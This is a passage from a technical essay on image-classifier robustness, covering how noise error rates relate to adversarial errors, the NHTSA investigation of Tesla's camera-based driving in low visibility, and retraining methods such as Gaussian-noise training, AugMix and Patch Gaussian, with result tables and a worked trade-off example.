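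The formula can predict the distance to one particular error quite well even when another error is much closer, as happened with a picture of a panda. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts an error of this kind at distance 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When the search allowed any wrong label, it found "indri" (a kind of lemur) at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance to "miniature poodle".

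The formula can also underestimate the distance to the nearest error when a classifier has had adversarial training, which means training on perturbations computed to fool it. The nearest errors of one such classifier, trained on small photographs, were further away than the formula predicted. Adversarial training made a similar classifier of handwritten digits more resistant to small perturbations but no more accurate on noise. For these classifiers, the error rate on noise is a poor predictor of the distance to the nearest error.

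One theorem holds for any classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies are within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, that distance is 0.23. The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean image.

The link is also specific to noise. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on Gaussian noise, tested it on other corruptions, and averaged the results over the five severity levels.

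| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| JPEG compression | 56.2% | 63.6% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Training on noisy images made the classifier more accurate on images with noise, glass blur or compression, but less accurate on images with fog or changed contrast. A developer therefore can't use accuracy on noisy images to measure general robustness.

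Testing a classifier on noisy inputs can still give a useful warning, because measuring its accuracy on them takes much less work than measuring the distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences against adversarial perturbations that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective. None of them improved accuracy on Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have given their inventors reason to doubt them.

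#### Whether nearby errors affect ordinary use

A small distance to the nearest error doesn't by itself raise the expected harm. In the example with μ = 1%, random noise still causes an error in only 1% of copies, and the formula already includes that rate. Nearby errors add to the expected harm only if something, such as an attacker, makes them occur more often than they would under random noise.

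Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, give a further reason to separate ordinary test errors from adversarial errors. They used an artificial image problem in which they knew the true boundary between the labels and could generate almost unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors were mostly near that boundary, on images that people would also find difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When the researchers allowed only changes that resulted in an image the problem could produce, the number of adversarial errors fell by 90%. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect.

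This suggests that most of the nearby errors involve images that would not arise naturally, which supports ignoring them in ordinary use. It also suggests that training with noise can remove many of these errors. But the evidence comes from one controlled problem, and photographs don't have a known boundary between classes to check against.

### When conditions make damaged images common or dangerous

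Even if few images are noisy on average, there can be long periods in which almost every image is. If 2% of a wildlife camera's pictures over a year are noisy, they could be a few in every hundred each night, or they could all come from one week with a faulty sensor. In the second case, the classifier has an error rate of 40% that week. The difference matters if errors do more harm when they occur together. For example, missing a few animals every night harms a survey much less than having no reliable records for a week.

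A single error can also be extremely harmful. As a hypothetical example, suppose fog affects only 0.1% of the images in a driving system, the error rate is 5% in fog and 1% in clear weather, and an error in fog does 10,000 times as much harm as one in clear weather. Fog then accounts for 98% of the expected harm, so a developer can't dismiss a kind of image just because it is rare.

The US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which steers and brakes using cameras while a driver supervises. NHTSA began the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in low visibility, and it initially covered about 2.4 million vehicles, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (新华社).

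By July 2026 the investigation had grown, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the American outlet Electrek. It covered about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, including one that killed someone and another that caused an injury. In these crashes, sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced what the cameras could see. NHTSA had moved to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it either closes an investigation or pushes for a recall.

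On July 2, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, due August 12, including one for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla announced in 2021 that it would remove the forward radar from two of its models and rely on cameras, and NHTSA thinks the document may show what the company knew about the weaknesses of that approach. The agency is also examining Tesla's 2024 decision to change the alert for degraded operation from red to yellow and remove its sound. That change matters to how harmful an error is, because a driver can prevent a crash only if the warning comes in time and the driver notices it.

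The investigation was apparently still open on December 5, 2026, with the same number of crashes. This comes from *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article that AI generated from public information, so it is weak evidence of the current status.

The nine crashes can't be turned into an error rate without knowing how far the cars drove in low visibility and how often drivers had to intervene. NHTSA also hasn't concluded that the software was at fault. Driving software does much more than label images, so a crash can have causes other than failed recognition. The case does show that natural damage to camera images can matter enough for a safety agency to investigate millions of vehicles.

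But it gives no reason to worry about unrealistic noise. Glare, fog and dust are ordinary on the road, and a developer should test for them with photographs taken in those conditions. Artificial fog is a doubtful substitute, because accuracy in it was a poor predictor of accuracy in real fog in the street-scene tests described earlier.

### When a search looks for the errors

The cost formula uses a fixed frequency for each kind of image in deployment, but a search can change how often each kind is selected. Suppose a classifier gives its highest scores for "leopard" to one random image in a million, and is wrong about all of those images. A single random image is very unlikely to produce such an error, but a program that searches ten million random images and keeps the one with the highest score will select an error more than 99.99% of the time.

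A mild form of this occurs whenever people look only at the images a classifier has flagged. Suppose 50 of a million images show a leopard, and the classifier flags all 50 but also flags 0.1% of the others. It then flags about 1,050 images, of which only about 5% show a leopard, even though its overall error rate is 0.1%.

A search for errors is stronger when a program can alter or create images, because it isn't limited to images a camera might take. A debate about advanced AI came to include the question of whether success on natural images is enough when such a search is possible.

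#### The debate about faces

In 2022, Katja Grace published a set of counterarguments to the view that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. One addressed the fear that an AI would learn human values but miss some small, vital part. Grace pointed out that programs had learned to generate realistic human faces without leaving out parts such as the nose, even though faces are complicated.

Nate Soares objected that the test should instead be whether the image a model rates as most face-like still looks human. A generator produces typical faces, similar to its training images. A search for the highest possible score can find an image very unlike them, which the model classifies as a face but a person would not.

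Ege Erdil made a similar point in a conversation with Ronny Fernandez. Erdil described a plan to design proteins by training a classifier to predict a property and then searching for the protein with the best predicted value. The result was useless because the search had moved to inputs unlike the training set, where the predictions were unreliable.

Erdil also contrasted low and high stakes, a distinction that applies to a classifier's errors. If a face generator produces one bad image in a million, it does little harm, and the developer learns about a new kind of failure and can correct it by further training. If a single error could be catastrophic, the developer can't wait for it to happen and then retrain. A low average error rate doesn't limit the damage in that case, because it doesn't measure how bad the worst error is.

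Fernandez agreed that the comparison with faces had a weakness, but saw a different one. People can judge almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a face, but are much less reliable at judging whether a complicated plan would have good results. They will not correct an error that looks like a success, however low the stakes. Fernandez was also less worried about rare errors and would have welcomed an error rate of one in a million, having expected a much higher one. Erdil replied that many systems would each make many decisions, so even rare errors would eventually occur.

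Both points apply to image classifiers. Retraining on errors requires people to supply the correct labels, which they often can't do for badly damaged photographs. A classifier that processes a billion images a day with an error rate of one in a million makes 1,000 errors a day. That many errors would be negligible in a photo album but may matter in a system that can injure people.

#### Objections from other readers

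Some readers objected that Soares's test doesn't match how people use image generators. These programs are trained to produce realistic images and do it better with more computing power, so nobody has to search for the maximum face score. Erdil answered that people avoid that search because they know it would fail, which was the point of the example.

One reader proposed retraining the classifier on the new images as the generator improves. This is reasonable when errors do little harm and people can label the images. It doesn't solve Erdil's high-stakes case unless developers can first find the dangerous errors in a simulation, as the same reader suggested.

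Several people in the discussion predicted what a search for the most face-like image would find, and one suggested running the experiment. Nguyen and colleagues had already done something close to it in 2014. Their searches produced regular patterns and static, which AlexNet labelled with confidence. This supports what Soares and Erdil said about the effect of a search on an ordinary classifier, but it doesn't settle what would happen with a classifier trained to resist such searches.

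#### Whether retraining can remove these errors

Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, asks why it matters that a classifier fails on specially constructed images if it works on the ones people naturally encounter. One answer is that many applications receive images from people who may want to fool them. Another is that these failures show that the classifier has learned something different from what its developers intended. That difference may be harmless on natural images but become dangerous when a powerful search optimizes for the classifier's score.

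Davis describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues that shows how a classifier can pass a very large test and still have such errors. They trained a network to distinguish points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. After a million training examples, it made no errors on 10 million random points. But its boundary was a stretched sphere that passed outside the larger sphere in some directions and inside the smaller one in others, so it misclassified some points on both spheres that the random sample had missed.

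Adversarial training can make a search for changes that fool a classifier much less effective. In a study by Madry and colleagues that Davis discusses, a classifier of handwritten digits trained this way failed only when the changes were fairly large. By then, people would recognise the changes, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make it a 4 or a 7.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo did something similar with photographs. They trained classifiers to resist changes of length up to 10, then searched for changes of length up to 30 that would alter the label. For comparison, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The changes that fooled the classifiers also changed what people saw when the images appeared for up to 0.8 seconds, whereas random changes of length 30 had no effect on people. The search had found real similarities between categories, not flaws that only the classifiers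 had. Davis took this as a sign that better training may eventually remove most adversarial errors, but warned against treating the problem as solved.

Readers of Davis's post were divided. One argued that adversarial training doesn't fix the underlying problem, because it only teaches the classifier to rely less on particular features. It also requires the developer to specify which changes an attacker can make, and it assumes that every image within a certain distance of a labelled photograph has the same label. That assumption is reasonable for slight changes to a picture of a dog, but it does not help with images unlike any in the training set.

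Another reader noted that a very large vision model relied on shape rather than texture for 87% of its decisions, compared with 96% for people. Smaller networks depend much more on texture, so the largest models' errors may look less strange to people. The same reader expected adversarial errors to remain, and a preference for shape doesn't show that a model can withstand a search for inputs that fool it.

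A third asked whether adding fine-grained noise to the training images would be enough. Nobody in the discussion answered with evidence, but Ford and colleagues' results suggest that it would only partly help. Training on Gaussian noise moderately improved resistance to adversarial perturbations, but adversarial training improved it more. Noise training didn't eliminate errors on noisy images either. A classifier of small photographs trained with σ = 0.15 labelled 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise.

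A developer whose classifier only labels photographs as they arrive can usually ignore these constructed errors if nobody has a reason to fool it and mistakes are easy to correct. If another program searches for images that the classifier scores highly, the developer should have people check a sample of the images it selects, because the error rate on those images can be far higher than on ordinary photographs.

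## Retraining on corrupted images and what it gains

Retraining a classifier on corrupted images almost always makes it more accurate on the same corruptions. Early experiments suggested that it did not improve accuracy on other corruptions. Later ones found that it can, mainly on corruptions similar to those used in training, and that the gain depends heavily on how severe the corruption is and what share of the training images are corrupted.

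### The procedure

The basic method adds one step to ordinary training.

1. Choose the corruptions to train on, if possible from a sample of deployment images. Set aside some unlike them for testing only.
2. Choose a range of strengths for each corruption. People should still be able to recognise the object at the highest one, because the image will keep its label.
3. Choose the training share λ. Many experiments use a half.
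4. For each batch, pick a fraction λ of the images at random and apply a randomly chosen corruption and strength to each.
5. Compute the loss against the original labels and update the weights as usual.
6. After training, measure accuracy on clean images, on the corruptions used in training and on those set aside.

The program applies the corruptions afresh to each batch, so the same photograph may be clean in one pass through the training set and noisy in the next. This also saves storage, because ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs, and storing each one with 15 corruptions at five severities would take 90 million files.

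Training can start from random weights ("from scratch") or from the weights of an existing classifier ("fine-tuning"). In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on noisy images both ways, and fine-tuning worked better than 120 passes through the training data from scratch. They started fine-tuning with the small step size at which the network's original training had ended, and reduced it once more when progress stopped.

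### Training on one distortion at a time

Geirhos and colleagues first compared people with three networks (VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152) trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They used twelve distortions and ran 82,880 trials, usually with five or six people per distortion. In each trial, a person saw an image for a fifth of a second, then a noise pattern meant to limit further processing in the brain, and then chose one of 16 categories.

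People and networks did about equally well on greyscale and colour-altered images. People were slightly better on low contrast and on two distortions of the image's wave patterns. They were much better on uniform noise, blur, rotation, images reduced to fine detail, and three distortions that jumble local structure. The networks also became strongly biased towards certain labels as the images got worse. With strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every image "bottle".

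These networks are now old, and the best models in the later LAION-C tests matched or beat people on other distortions. In the second half of the earlier study, the researchers trained new ResNet-50s from scratch on a 16-category version of ImageNet, about a fifth the size of the full training set, with one distortion per network. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on, so the earlier networks' weakness did not come from their design.

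The networks did badly on most distortions they had not been trained on. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise had close to chance accuracy (6.25%) on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two look similar to people. Training on half uniform noise and half another distortion helped a little with some unfamiliar distortions, but those networks also trained for twice as long, which may explain the improvement.

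Finally, the researchers trained two networks on eight kinds of image each, leaving out either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. Both were accurate on everything they had trained on but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that training on distorted images may not be enough for general robustness, because nobody can train on every possible distortion.

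### Noise training that reaches other corruptions

Rusak and colleagues got a much better result from plain Gaussian noise. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with noise added to only half of each batch and tried nine noise strengths. The best standard deviation was about 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C.

They also trained the classifier against noise designed to be as harmful as possible. A small second network, the generator, turned random numbers into noise and was trained to raise the classifier's loss. The total size of the noise was fixed, and in the simplest version the generator produced the noise for each pixel independently. They trained the two networks alternately. In each batch, half of the images were clean, 30% had noise from the current generator, and 20% had noise from earlier ones so that the classifier didn't forget them.

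| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C, all 15 corruptions | The 12 that are not noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, five strengths from 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise, independent pixels | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Learned noise in small patterns, plus stylised photographs | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

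The last column is the fairest test, because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions. Training with Gaussian noise of strength 0.5 raised accuracy on nine of the twelve non-noise corruptions. Accuracy rose from 53% to 62% on JPEG compression, from 45% to 55% on pixelation and from 27% to 38% on glass blur. It did not change on brightness and contrast, and it fell from 46% to 44% on fog. Training with learned noise added little accuracy on these twelve but a lot on the noise corruptions. The typical change per pixel value needed to make the classifier fail was 0.10 after ordinary training, 0.19 after training with Gaussian noise and 0.35 after training with learned noise.

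Several differences could explain why Geirhos and colleagues saw so little transfer. Rusak and colleagues point to the strength of the noise. Geirhos and colleagues added uniform noise to images at 30% contrast. At w = 0.35 this noise has a standard deviation of 0.20, which relative to the picture is like 0.67 at full contrast, and they also used much larger values of w. The strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of 0.38. Near-chance accuracy under extreme noise is therefore compatible with useful gains under moderate noise. Rusak and colleagues also fine-tuned on the full ImageNet rather than training from scratch on a fifth of it, which may have helped.

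Ford and colleagues used moderate noise, so its strength doesn't explain their smaller gains and clear losses on fog and contrast. The cause may be that they added noise to every training image. Noisy copies made at one strength all lie at about the same distance from the original image, so a classifier trained only on them learns little about closer images, as Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*. When they added noise of strength 0.05 to every training image, the classifier's loss was lowest at almost exactly that strength and higher for both cleaner and noisier images.

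Leaving half of each batch clean largely solved this. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 74.6% after ordinary training, 80.5% with noise on every image and 85.0% with noise on half. On ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, the figures were 47.5%, 46.7% and 55.2%. The researchers also tuned the noise strength separately for each method, so the share of noisy images was not the only difference. On CIFAR-10, the half-clean classifier trained with noise twice as strong. Even so, a developer trying noise training should start with half the images clean and test several strengths.

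### Patch Gaussian and AugMix

A batch can mix clean and noisy images, and so can a single image. Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, add noise to one square of each picture:

1. Pick a random point in the image as the centre of the square.
2. Pick the width of the square. For 224-pixel ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50, this was a random number up to 250, so the square could cover anything from one pixel to the whole picture.
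3. Pick a noise strength at random between 0 and 1.
4. Add Gaussian noise of that strength inside the square, cut off any part outside the picture, and clip the pixel values.

Part of the picture is noisy, but the classifier can still use fine detail in the rest. The table gives the mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | mCE, all 15 | mCE without noise |
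|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.4% | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Noise on the whole image | 75.6% | 73.9 | 75.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Patch Gaussian | 76.0% | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| ResNet-200 | Ordinary | 78.6% | 67.5 | 68.6 |
| ResNet-200 | Noise on the whole image | 78.7% | 65.8 | 67.8 |
| ResNet-200 | Patch Gaussian | 78.7% | 60.4 | 63.4 |

Patch Gaussian worked better than adding noise to all of every image, especially in the larger network. Rusak and colleagues' simpler method, which covers half the images entirely with noise and leaves the rest clean, did better still. On the twelve corruptions other than noise, its ResNet-50 reached 47.1% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for Patch Gaussian.

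AugMix uses no noise or blur at all. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, start from simple operations such as rotating an image, shifting it sideways, or reducing its number of brightness levels ("posterizing"). They left out operations that also appear in ImageNet-C, such as changes in contrast and brightness. The program then makes each training image as follows:

1. Make three altered copies of the photograph, applying between one and three random operations to each.
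2. Average the copies with random weights that add up to 1.
3. Blend the result with the original photograph in a random proportion.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.60 in the original and 0.50, 0.80 and 0.20 in the three copies, which have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted average of the copies is 0.53. If the original gets 40% of the final blend, the pixel ends up at 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.53, or about 0.56. Applying many operations in a row can make an image unrecognisable, but averaging several short chains gives variety while keeping the result close to the photograph.

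AugMix also changes the loss. The program makes two such images from each photograph and penalises the classifier if its predictions for the three versions disagree. With p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the three lists of softmax numbers, M for their average, y for the correct label and w for the weight of the penalty:

total loss = loss(p₀, y) + w × JS

JS = ⅓ × [KL(p₀, M) + KL(p₁, M) + KL(p₂, M)]

KL(p, M) is the sum over all labels of p × ln(p / M). It is zero if p and M are the same. If a classifier choosing between cat and dog gives "cat" 90%, 90% and 60% on the three images, the average is 80% and JS is about 0.06. The penalty doesn't use the correct label, so it is lower when the classifier's answers for the three images are more alike, whether or not they are right.

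Hendrycks and colleagues measured what each part adds, using a network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Error on corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% |
| One random chain of operations | 17.0% |
| One random chain, with the penalty | 14.7% |
| Mixed chains, without the penalty | 13.1% |
| Mixed chains, with the penalty (AugMix) | 11.2% |

Varied operations alone account for about 10 of the 16 points. On ImageNet-C, AugMix reduced ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. When Rusak and colleagues tested the published AugMix network, it scored 50.4% on the twelve non-noise corruptions, better than networks trained with Gaussian or learned noise alone. A developer who doesn't expect noise in particular therefore has good reason to prefer AugMix to noise training.

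### When mild adversarial training helps

Adversarial training, which uses perturbations computed to fool the classifier, has performed poorly on ordinary corruptions. Rusak and colleagues tested published networks trained this way. A ResNet-50 scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2% after ordinary training, and a ResNet-152's accuracy on foggy images fell from 49.1% to 4.6%.

Kireev and colleagues found that the perturbations usually used in training are too large to improve accuracy on corrupted images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a classifier scored 74.5% after ordinary training and 73.8% after training with perturbations up to the standard limit of 8/255 per pixel value. With a limit of 1/255, one brightness level in an ordinary image file, it scored 82.7%. Larger perturbations lower accuracy on clean images, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it.

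The gain was much smaller on larger photographs. The table includes a version that limits the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value. It also includes RLAT, which perturbs the features inside the network as well as the image.

| Training | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, limit per pixel value | 82.7% | 47.7% |
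| Adversarial, limit on total length | 83.4% | 48.4% |
| AugMix | 88.6% | 59.3% |
| AugMix with RLAT | 89.6% | 61.1% |

On CIFAR-10, mild adversarial training improved overall accuracy in each category of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital), although accuracy on fog and contrast fell. The method doesn't require guessing which corruptions will occur. For photographs of normal size, though, a gain of one point hardly justifies the extra computation, and the method makes more sense as an addition to AugMix than as a replacement.

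### Similarity between training and test corruptions

All these methods leave some or all of the test corruptions out of training, and the papers introducing them present the scores as evidence of robustness to unfamiliar damage. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) showed that leaving out the test corruptions is not enough, because the training images can still closely resemble them. For example, averaging copies of an image shifted sideways produces something very like motion blur. Classifiers trained on such images did well on motion blur without being trained on it.

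To measure similarity, the researchers ran clean and altered images through a network trained without the augmentations under study and recorded how much each alteration changed the network's features on average. The distance between a training method and a corruption is the gap between the corruption's average change and that of the closest of 100,000 random alterations that the method produces.

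They calculated this distance for 512 combinations of nine simple operations and trained a classifier with each combination. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10, but not for brightness. For those 12, classifiers tended to make fewer errors on a corruption when their training images were closer to it.

A few training images similar to a corruption are enough to keep a classifier's error on it low. In one experiment, the training images had a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. The study therefore compared each test corruption with the closest training alteration, not the average one. Because a small share of the training images is enough for each corruption, a developer can cover many corruptions at once.

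The researchers then built a test called ImageNet-C-bar from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. They made 30 new ones, kept the ten whose features differed most from ImageNet-C's, and adjusted the strengths until an ordinary classifier made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. The table gives the reduction in error compared with ordinary training. AutoAugment is a set of operations that a search program chose to improve accuracy on clean images, and DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through an altered image-processing network.

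| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Stylised photographs | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Learned noise | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method reduced error less on the new corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar than on those in ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C, but on ImageNet-C-bar Patch Gaussian lost almost all of its advantage, while AugMix kept more than half. Five accurate models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new test isn't simply harder. Even the best method, DeepAugment with AugMix, reduced error by only about 2 points on a pattern called inverse sparkles, compared with 31 points on noise made of a single wave pattern.

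A claim that a method "improves robustness by nine points" depends on which corruptions are in the test. Mintun and colleagues liken the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C to a test set with only 15 examples. They recommend a second set of corruptions that differs from the first and that nobody uses during development. It can be hard to tell which corruptions count as different. For example, Rusak and colleagues point out that posterizing, one of the AugMix operations, looks much like JPEG compression.

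Similarity between corruptions also helps to explain a result that seems to contradict Geirhos and colleagues. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on all corruptions but one and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy was between 85% and 95% for each of 13 corruptions, but most of the omitted corruptions closely resembled others in the training set. With two other kinds of noise still in training, accuracy on impulse noise was 90%, compared with 54% after ordinary training. When fog was left out, accuracy on it was less than one percentage point higher than after ordinary training.

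### Why noise training can hurt on fog and contrast

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Broad, low-frequency waves carry gradual changes such as a bright sky above dark ground, and narrow, high-frequency waves carry edges and texture. Most of the variation in natural photographs is at low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it obscures fine detail much more than broad shapes.

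Yin and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on noisy images learns to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns. This helps with corruptions that mostly affect detail, such as noise and many kinds of blur, but hurts with those that mostly affect broad patterns, such as fog and changes in contrast. Their CIFAR-10 results fit this account.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
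|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 81.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% |

When the researchers removed everything except fine detail (high frequencies) from ImageNet photographs, the pictures looked almost blank to people, but a network trained on them was right more than half the time. They also built a classifier with a filter that removes fine detail before the first layer. Like noise training, the filter raised accuracy on glass blur and pixelation and lowered it on fog and contrast, which supports the explanation that noise training makes a classifier rely less on fine detail.

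Frequency alone does not explain whether retraining helps. When the researchers trained a classifier on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy fell from 96% to 91% in the lightest fog and from 74% to 46% in the thickest. This is likely because a classifier can ignore fine detail but not the broad patterns that make up most of the image.

The losses on fog also depend on how the developer applies the noise. Yin and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained with noise on every ImageNet picture, lost about 10 points of accuracy on fog and 9 on contrast. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with stronger noise on half the pictures, and it lost 2 points on fog and none on contrast. Training on the clean half probably kept the model using fine detail. AutoAugment improved accuracy on both fog and contrast, so training with a varied mix of image operations is another way to avoid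 these losses.

### Results from 2026 and large pretrained models

Newer methods still show the pattern that Mintun and colleagues found. *Suppress and Diversify* describes a method that changes the filters in the network's first stage. Early in training, between passes, the program compares each filter's output on clean images with its output on corrupted copies. It keeps the half of the filters whose output changes least and replaces the rest with shuffled and flipped versions of the ones it kept. Ordinary training then continues. The method adds about 0.01% to the time of each pass in which it runs.

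| Classifier | Clean accuracy | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| with the new method | 74.5% | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| with the new method | 74.9% | 68.1 | 75.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training recipe | 80.7% | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| with the new method | 79.5% | 61.5 | 65.0 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern training recipe | 84.0% | 53.6 | 53.1 |
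| with the new method | 82.9% | 50.7 | 50.1 |

The new method lowers ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) by 4.3 on ImageNet-C but by only 1.2 on the dissimilar corruptions. With AugMix, the result on the dissimilar corruptions is slightly worse. AugMix itself lowers mCE by 3.9 in this comparison, compared with 12.2 in the original study, so its benefit depends heavily on the rest of the training.

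The newer network and the modern recipe, which combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation, give the largest improvements in the table. The recipe alone lowers ResNet-50's mCE by 10.2 on ImageNet-C and by 13.3 on ImageNet-C-bar. For a developer with an old classifier, updating the network and the recipe is therefore a better first step than trying a specialised method.

The same study gives a reason to check any gain on real images. On street scenes, the method raised the Mask2Former model's score by 6.3 points under artificial corruptions but lowered it by 0.2 points in real fog, rain, snow and darkness.

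Few developers can repeat the pretraining of a large model trained on web images, so fine-tuning is usually the only practical way to retrain one. Fine-tuning can work very well on unfamiliar distortions, as it did in Li and colleagues' LAION-C experiment, where the gain was smallest on the distortion the model already handled best.

Retraining may gain much less on common corruptions. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the worst of six corruptions lowered the DINOv2 classifier's ImageNet accuracy by 4.4 points. Retraining could recover at most 4.4 points at the strengths they tested, unless it also raised accuracy on clean images. The losses were larger on photographs of food, so a developer should measure the loss on the deployment categories before deciding to retrain.

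## How retraining can make the training set unrepresentative of deployment

Retraining on corrupted images can make a classifier more accurate on them but increase its total errors in deployment. Corrupted images often make up half of the training set but only a few percent of the images in deployment, so retraining may reduce accuracy on the ordinary images that make up the rest. The new training set can also differ from deployment in its types of corruption or its mix of classes, and some labels may no longer fit the damaged images.

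### What training with share λ minimises

If a fraction λ of the training images are corrupted, training looks for the weights that minimise

training loss = (1 − λ) × clean loss + λ × corrupted loss

The loss that matters in use has the same form, with the deployment share π in place of λ:

deployment loss = (1 − π) × clean loss + π × corrupted loss

Suppose corrupted images make up a fraction λ of the training set and π of deployment inputs, and a small change to the weights raises the clean loss by a and lowers the corrupted loss by b. The training loss falls if b/a is greater than (1 − λ)/λ, but the deployment loss falls only if b/a is greater than (1 − π)/π. If λ = 50% and π = 2%, these thresholds are 1 and 49. A change that lowers the corrupted loss by twice as much as it raises the clean loss would therefore reduce the training loss but increase the deployment loss.

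The two losses do not conflict if one set of weights minimises both. The value of λ then hardly matters, as long as the training set has enough images of each kind. Whether such weights exist depends on what the classifier can represent.

### An example with two features

Suppose a classifier has to separate two equally common classes using two measurements of each image, one of fine detail and one of outline. Within each class, the measurements are independent and normally distributed, and both have a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other. On clean images, the variance is 0.25 for fine detail and 1 for outline, so fine detail separates the classes better. Noise adds 4 to the variance of fine detail and doesn't affect outline.

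The classifier multiplies fine detail by a weight a, adds the outline, and chooses the class from the sign of the total. With Φ as before for the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, its error rate is

error = Φ(−(a + 1) / √(a² × variance of detail + variance of outline))

The best weight for clean images is a = 4, which gives an error rate of 1.3% (Φ(−5/√5)) on clean images and 27.4% (Φ(−5/√69)) on noisy ones. The table gives the best weight for several training shares, assuming for simplicity that training minimises the error rate itself.

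| Training share λ | Weight on fine detail | Clean error | Noisy error | Deployment error if π = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 1.3% | 27.4% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 3.75 | 1.3% | 27.1% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 1.3 | 2.6% | 21.3% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 6.3% | 15.7% | 6.5% |
| 100% | 0.24 | 11.0% | 13.3% | 11.0% |

Retraining on a set in which half the images are noisy cuts the error rate on noisy images from 27.4% to 15.7% but more than triples the overall error rate in deployment. Out of 10,000 images in deployment, 200 are noisy. Retraining removes about 23 errors on those and adds about 490 on the other 9,800. It would reduce the total number of errors only if more than about 30% of deployment images were noisy. At the actual share of 2%, it would reduce the total harm only if an error on a noisy image did more than about 21 times as much harm as an error on a clean one.

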